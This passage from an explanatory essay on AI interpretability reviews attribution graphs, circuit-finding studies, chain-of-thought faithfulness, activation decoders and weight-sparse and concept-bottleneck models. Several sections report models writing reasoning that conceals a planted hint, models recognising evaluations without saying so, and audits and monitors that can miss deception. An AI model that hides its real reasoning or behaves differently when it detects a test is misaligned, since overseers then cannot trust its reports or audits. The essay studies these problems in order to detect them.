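| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model answers with something that isn't a capital |
| Replace Texas with California, using features from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The swap is the best evidence here because the model gave the particular new answer that the explanation predicted. Suppressing features is weaker evidence, since it can damage an answer in many uninteresting ways. Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

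The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas, so the explanation "the model works out the state first" is true but incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues found the results of such experiments generally consistent with their graphs, with some deviations. Some of that agreement is automatic because the method holds activations before a chosen layer at fixed values, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

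They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that "something near 36 plus something near 60" is "about 92". Another adds the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer described the method schools teach, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph for the same conversation contained the two paths instead. A model learns to explain addition from explanations people have written, but it learns to add through whatever adjustments to its weights improve its predictions, so its explanation need not match its method.

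The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum, for example just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the explanation implies. This result makes it harder to dismiss the explanation as one made up to fit a single prompt.

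These are selected successes, though. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, the findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying and chose which cases to publish.

### Circuits that fit every task

A circuit can pass tests on its own task and still reveal little about how the model performs it. Removing a laptop's battery stops a spreadsheet from working, but the battery doesn't explain how the spreadsheet calculates. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this problem in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with about two to four billion weights and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions.

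For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated effect and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these. They then measured

reuse = share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

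If accuracy on addition falls 60 points when the addition circuit is removed and 58 points when another task's circuit is removed, the gap is only 2 points, and the "addition circuit" has little to do with addition in particular. The researchers did all this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts and once with single neurons. They estimated effects with both a version of edge attribution patching that averages slopes between two runs and relevance patching, which needs a single backward run.

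| Measure and method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, attribution patching | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, attribution patching | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The large parts recur across examples but contribute as much to other tasks. The neurons are specific to a task, but most of them change from one example to the next.

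The first half of this result is partly explained by the number of parts in the model. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, or 234 parts in total. A tenth of these is about 23 parts, and more than nine in ten of the parts selected with attribution patching were MLP blocks. Circuits chosen this way contain most of the model's MLP blocks, so they are almost certain to overlap. The researchers also consider the possibility that the shared circuits are a real finding, because models may reuse general-purpose parts across tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

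Low reuse among neurons doesn't show that the model lacks a common method either. In Claude's addition graph, the feature for 6 and 9 has no role in 12 + 31, although that sum might use the same kind of lookup. A list of neurons that recur across all sums would leave out these lookups. In a model with 229,376 neurons, each example's circuit has about 23,000, and a reuse of 3.9% means that only about 900 of them recur. Still, removing the recurring neurons generally did far more damage to the task in which they recurred than to the others, except for naming who receives something, where removing them changed nothing.

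In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The disagreement between the two methods is a bigger problem. For the same task and model, the circuits of heads and blocks they found had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. With attribution patching alone, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, so a circuit reported for a task such as addition partly reflects the method used to find it.

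### How many of the neurons were needed?

Cammarata's essay on clean networks includes a demonstration in which Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons reduced the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, and the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability at 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. He used groups of 12 neurons, which each have only 4,096 subsets, and tested every subset.

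His questions took two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. He ran the model on a question about the first step alone, copied the 12 neurons' activations into its run on the full question, and checked whether its answer changed to "Simba". Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never changed an answer.

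| Model | Questions where the 12 neurons changed the answer | Fewest neurons needed for *The Lion King* | Changed answers for which two separate subsets each sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

In more than half of these cases, then, a researcher could have correctly named either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons as sufficient. This happened mostly when the model's raw score for the right answer was only slightly higher than its score for the first-step answer. When the lead was less than 4, 13 of 15 questions had separate subsets that each sufficed, compared with 4 of 13 when the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so these counts are exploratory.

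We would expect this pattern because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.6. If the lead is 2, any four are enough to change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four, so no one set is uniquely responsible. If the lead is 5, it takes nine, and any two sets of nine must share at least six neurons. This ambiguity is milder than in the XOR networks, where different algorithms fitted the same network, but it would still be wrong to conclude that these 18 neurons are the mechanism.

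Yavuz's other experiment gives more reason for caution. Using ten two-choice questions about capital cities, he found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect.

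The two standard interventions disagree because these neurons have nearly the same activation whatever the question is. The activations typically had a size of 2.53 and varied by only 0.12. Zeroing a steady signal can disrupt a computation even if the signal carries no information about Paris or Stockholm. Comparison with random neurons doesn't reveal this, so Yavuz recommends also copying in activations from other questions.

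The *Lion King* groups did better on that test but weren't perfect. They had little effect when used on a different two-step question. However, copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect was just disruption. All these models have under two billion weights, and Yavuz didn't test the original 18 neurons.

### What written reasoning leaves out

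Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is much easier to read than a circuit, but it explains an answer only if the written steps affect the answer and include everything that was decisive. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that chains of thought often fail to meet these conditions.

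Researchers usually test a model's self-reports by adding a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question, seeing whether the model switches to C, and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In one set of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which leads to 4. The attribution graph corrected this written account by showing that the model had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8, which nothing in the text revealed.

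A model's written reasoning can also contain errors that it doesn't carry into later steps. For example, a model writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

Hint tests may exaggerate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, and the models in these tests are now old. The results also depend on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. On an easy question, it may settle on an answer early and then produce reasoning that doesn't change it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence of such "performative" reasoning, but also evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) injects errors into the reasoning and measures whether they affect what follows.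 It concludes that the difficulty of the task affects how much the written reasoning matters.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correct answers and faithful reasoning across data sets and models. But its measure of unfaithfulness at the answer step rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer. The rank correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. By this measure, the reasoning is least reliable when the answer is in doubt, which is also when people are most likely to read it.

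Many researchers still assume that a model's chain-of-thought text reflects its actual computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7% of them, a central method or safety argument depended on this assumption. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Can a decoder's description predict behaviour?

A correct explanation should help someone predict what would happen if the situation were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this idea to test explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misreported the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI agent investigating the error proposed that the parameter names "max" and "min" were causing it. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in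 one of 30 attempts.

The researchers collected thousands of such cases, mostly from real conversations, along with edits that had made a large difference and plausible edits that hadn't. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to tell the two kinds of edit apart, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools that read the target model's activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders.

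None of the tools improved Opus's predictions for either target model. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't change the result, nor did having another model optimise the use of the tools overnight. The tool outputs influenced the predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they lacked the relevant information or misled the predictor.

The descriptions from natural language autoencoders nearly always mentioned both the thing that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that actually changed the behaviour. Omitting the cause is a different failure from inventing details, such as a king who isn't in the text, because a decoder can accurately describe what a model represents without explaining why the model acted as it did.

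The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier "auditing games", in which researchers fine-tune a model to hide something and an investigator has to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think such secrets are easier to find because the activations represent something unrelated to the conversation. For example, if a model trained to conceal a word represents that word while discussing the weather, the word stands out. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, among hundreds of other things.

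The test covered only tools that read activations, because anyone allowed to intervene could have run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Some effects may be impossible to predict from activations alone, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict their own reactions to edits. The models improved a great deal, even on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. But when the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on data about Qwen3-8B, and the reverse, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Training can therefore improve self-reports, but so far the improvement seems to come from learning facts about a model's behaviour that an outsider could also learn. There was no sign that a model can consult its own workings in a way an outsider can't.

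### Reasoning that never becomes text

Written reasoning has faults, but people can inspect it. In an ordinary language model, attention lets later steps use earlier activations, but results from the last layers can return to the first layers only as a written token. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, while an activation vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. Some experimental designs feed activations back into the model instead of tokens, which lets it pass far more information between steps but leaves no text to read.

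Researchers could still run some tests after this change, such as planting hints or editing prompts, because these need only inputs and outputs. But they would have to alter activations to inject an error into the reasoning, and they would depend on decoders to read that reasoning. They could also no longer use the written steps as a rough check on a decoder's output. The Dallas example shows that researchers can trace a single unwritten step, but tracing thousands would be much harder because most current methods explain one token at a time.

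### Readings taken before a release

Developers already use decoders on models they later release. Anthropic presents natural language autoencoders as a way to learn what Claude "thinks but doesn't say" in pre-release tests. According to Noqta, Anthropic used them in its 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented a situation as an evaluation without saying so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, in the published research, the decoder's descriptions indicated that Claude was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

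The difference between tests and ordinary conversations matters more than the 26% figure, because a decoder that simply tended to invent remarks about being tested should have done so in both. Developers therefore learned that a model not mentioning a test is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one. But the decoder could still be guessing from the text of a problem that looks like a benchmark.

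The readings also don't show whether recognising a test changed what the model did, which would take an intervention to establish, such as subtracting the test-related direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the system cards (the safety reports published with a model) for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 used internal readings on questions with no known answer. These included whether a model recognised a test without saying so, reasoned about its grader, or had negative emotions that it didn't express. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust them.

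Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their decoders mainly for generating hypotheses to check by other means. In one case, Claude had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the decoder pointed to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in each of four such published cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The decoder may still have saved time, but these cases don't show that it finds causes nobody would have thought of.

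### The November 2026 verdict and the 2027 goal

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues give three reasons why explanations fall short. An analysis can find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. The methods scale poorly to large models and long outputs. Even a correct account of a mechanism doesn't ensure control, because other parts of the network may compensate when someone changes that mechanism. They consider these open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, but also see "a clear gap between mechanistic explanation and reliable control or safety guarantees".

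Incomplete coverage is the biggest problem for claims that something is absent. If an audit covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, one could still exist in the other 70%, or in the part of the original model that a replacement model fails to reproduce. Barez and colleagues want auditors to state what they covered, for example that they found no such circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that their own attribution graphs would miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

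In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the company the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This goal is weaker than a guarantee, because a tool can catch problems without explaining them, as the sleeper-agent detector did. But nobody knows how many problems a model has, so it is hard to tell whether tools detect most of them. Researchers can plant problems and count how many their tools find, as in the auditing games. However, the tools that did well in those games did not help with the behaviour Karvonen and colleagues found in ordinary use, so a high score on planted problems could greatly overstate how many natural ones the tools would catch.

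## Networks trained to be readable

Explanations found by auditing a finished model may be incomplete or wrong. Developers could instead force a network into a more readable form during training. Researchers have trained vision models to judge similarity more like people do, and retrained an autoencoder so that a verifier could bound its errors more tightly. Neither change simplifies the network's own computation, but other designs restrict that computation directly.

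### Holding most weights at zero

A neuron in an ordinary language model can read from thousands of entries in the residual stream, which makes its role hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with almost every weight set to zero. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron has only a few connections, so a person can follow them one by one.

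Each training step works like this:

1. The usual update changes all the weights a little.
2. The program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If the weights are 0.9, −0.02, 0.3 and −0.7 and half may survive, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7.
3. The next update still includes the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if the update makes it larger than the weakest survivor.

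The network starts out dense, and the limit tightens over roughly the first half of training. A milder rule also keeps only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

### Cutting out a circuit

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

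To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every part of the model an on-off switch. A part here is very small, such as one neuron or one entry that a block reads from the stream. A part that is off stays at its average value. Gradient descent then sets the switches to minimise

task loss + c × (number of parts left on)

where c sets how much each extra part costs. A switch has no useful slope, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The target is the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

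The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections:

- In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is practically constant, so it attends to wherever the quotation mark was.
- The head copies the value to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

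The model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is switched off, and removing the circuit severely damages its performance. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. But the main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. The circuit therefore explains how the model does this task, but not everything its neurons do.

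A circuit for nested lists, which decides whether to close one list or two, gave a better test of understanding. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Two brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

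### Readable circuits can still be wrong

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The third, which tracks the type of a variable, was only partly readable. Some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

The circuits also fall short of the standard set by causal scrubbing, which requires that an irrelevant part can take any value it normally has. Holding the part at its average is a much easier test. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on simple English tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, but reported evidence that the circuits don't match what the full model computes. The objection is plausible because pruning looks for any small set of parts that can do the task, and the full model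 may do it another way.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without first choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, found the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If zeroing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it under the rule leaves the loss 0.0002 above normal, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect and apply to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply could recover no more than 25%.

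On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably, as did 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained, compared with only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. About a quarter of the sparse weights with large effects passed. Sparsity therefore helps a great deal, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

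### Concept bottlenecks and leaks

A concept bottleneck restricts what a network can base its final decision on. In the original design, from 2020, a bird classifier might first score concepts such as "red beak" and "long tail", then choose the species using only those scores. People supply the concepts, and the training examples come with labels for them.

The scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose "red beak" is 0.91 for red-beaked finches and 0.93 for red-beaked parrots. A reader would conclude that both birds have red beaks, but the next step can use the second decimal to tell the species apart.

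The arithmetic is still correct despite the leak, but a concept's label can mislead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Someone could predict exactly how changing this concept would affect the output without realizing that it encodes gender. The bottleneck therefore guarantees that the decision uses a particular variable, but not that the label describes everything in it.

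### A language model with named concepts

Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, around this idea. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right. An AI system labelled the model's training text with 33,732 concepts. The model also learns 101,196 "unknown" concepts without labels.

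Just before the output, the model splits its final activation h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Every token's score is then an exact sum of contributions from these parts. Suppose the score for "goal" is 3.5, of which 2.7 comes from the known concept "football", 0.5 from an unknown concept and 0.3 from the residual. A person can see from these figures that "football" contributed most.

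The sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless, because the residual is whatever remains after subtracting them from h. Error terms make attribution graphs exact in the same way. Training therefore discourages the model from relying on the residual. By one measure, the concepts accounted for 88% of the final scores, but this measure includes both known and unknown concepts. In the example above, it would be 91%, although the only named concept contributed 77%.

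To limit leakage, training often replaces the model's own concept scores with the correct labels, especially early on. A penalty also discourages overlap between known and unknown concepts, but it detects only linear overlap and can't detect extra information hidden within a single concept such as "sports". The measured overlap nearly doubled when the developers trained the model to follow instructions.

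The names fit reasonably well. An AI judge rated how closely each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promotes most, and the average was 3.8 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 means mostly a match. Naming a concept didn't automatically let people control it. After the main training, some of the less common concepts never became active however strongly they were pushed, so the developers had to train the model to respond.

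The backbone that calculates the concepts is an otherwise ordinary transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

They compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute:

| Model | Average before instruction training (7 tests) | Average after instruction training (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
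| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models before instruction training and about 26% below afterwards. The models differ in data and compute as well as design, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts. All of these models are far behind the best current ones.

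### Fewer active neurons, visible curves and exact code

Feature-sparse training limits how many neurons are active at once. In the main model of *Sparse Transformer* (2026), each MLP block keeps only its eight strongest activations for a token. The neurons mostly had one clear meaning, and their descriptions scored 0.866 on an automated test. Even if Goodfire is right that most neurons in ordinary models are already readable, this limit would greatly shorten the list of neurons that someone has to read for each token. However, it doesn't prevent one neuron from responding to different things in different texts.

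Barez and colleagues also include Kolmogorov–Arnold networks among the designs meant to be readable from the start. In these networks, each connection has its own adjustable curve, and the neurons only add:

neuron = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …

where each φ is a function of one number. Such a network could multiply two numbers by using

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

One layer would compute x + y and x − y with straight lines, and the next would apply two parabolas. A person can plot these curves and recognise them. The design is named after a theorem that continuous functions of several variables can be built from one-variable functions and addition, but these one-variable functions can be extremely jagged. The design therefore ensures that people can plot each step, but the plots may still be meaningless to them, and a large network would have millions of plots.

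Turning a network into a program would give the most exact explanation of it. Sawant and Krejčí describe this hope as translating a network's representations into rules that a computer can execute. The reverse is easier, and a tool called Tracr does it by converting a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct explanation is known before the network exists. But this works only for tasks that someone already knows how to program, which excludes most uses of language models.

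*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trains a restricted transformer on examples. Its parts read and write separate variables, each with a fixed set of values, so a computer can convert the trained network into code. If the conversion is exact, the code faithfully describes the network for every input. But it may be thousands of lines long, with numbers instead of meaningful variable names. Extracting code from an ordinary network is harder, because a short program will usually be only approximate, and an exact one may amount to a list of the weights.

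### A readable form is not yet an understandable network

Sparsity doesn't even guarantee that anyone can find the smallest circuit. The friendship network, which shows why that problem is hard, is already very sparse. With 1,000 people, each friendship neuron has only two of 1,000 possible incoming connections. Gradient descent may never produce such a network, but a limit on the number of connections doesn't exclude it.

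Constraining each part of a network does not limit the size of the network. At ten seconds per weight, reading ten million nonzero weights would take more than three years without a break. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and suggest that people may need AI to understand them. They also think capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

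The quotation circuit uses human concepts, but the researchers chose a task about quotation marks, which humans invented. A sparse chess network might have a few clear connections between concepts that even a grandmaster would have to learn. A concept bottleneck begins with human concepts, but Steerling-8B has three unknown concepts for every known one.

The best reply is that people rarely need to understand a whole model. The nested-list circuit is a tiny part of one model, but the researchers still used it to predict a failure, which they then confirmed. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest doing the same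 for narrow but important behaviour such as deception.

This is a good reason to build such networks, but the explanations they give are partial, so they are more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. A monitor can catch a harmful request that activates the concept "weapons", but if no such concept is active, the relevant information may have gone through an unknown concept, the residual or a leak.

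### Is the cost inherent?

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because current chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and can't do this when zeros are scattered among them. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its block-multiplying units and about 60 trillion elsewhere. Even a chip designed for scattered connections would need extra wiring to route each number separately, so Gao and colleagues think these models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

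The rest looks more like an engineering problem. Many neurons stop working during training, and Gao and colleagues doubt that their method is good at finding the best weights to keep. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its ability and made its circuits smaller. *Sparse Transformer* similarly found that a moderately wider network can make up for extreme limits on active neurons. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, Drori's design, a sparse core with a dense output layer, loses less ability than a fully sparse model.

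Concept bottlenecks seem to carry a much smaller penalty. Madsen and colleagues trained networks of various sizes with and without the concept module, and found that the penalty was small and didn't grow with scale. This is a fairer comparison than the one with other companies' models, although the largest run used less than 0.5% of Steerling-8B's compute.

But the loss in performance stays small only if the model can bypass its concepts through the residual. When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a smaller version, its score on a test of everyday reasoning fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The concept module also leaves the earlier layers unrestricted, while weight sparsity applies to nearly the whole network. So far, the constraint that reduces performance less also explains less of the network. That need not always be so, but Gao and colleagues found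 it hard to scale weight-sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable.
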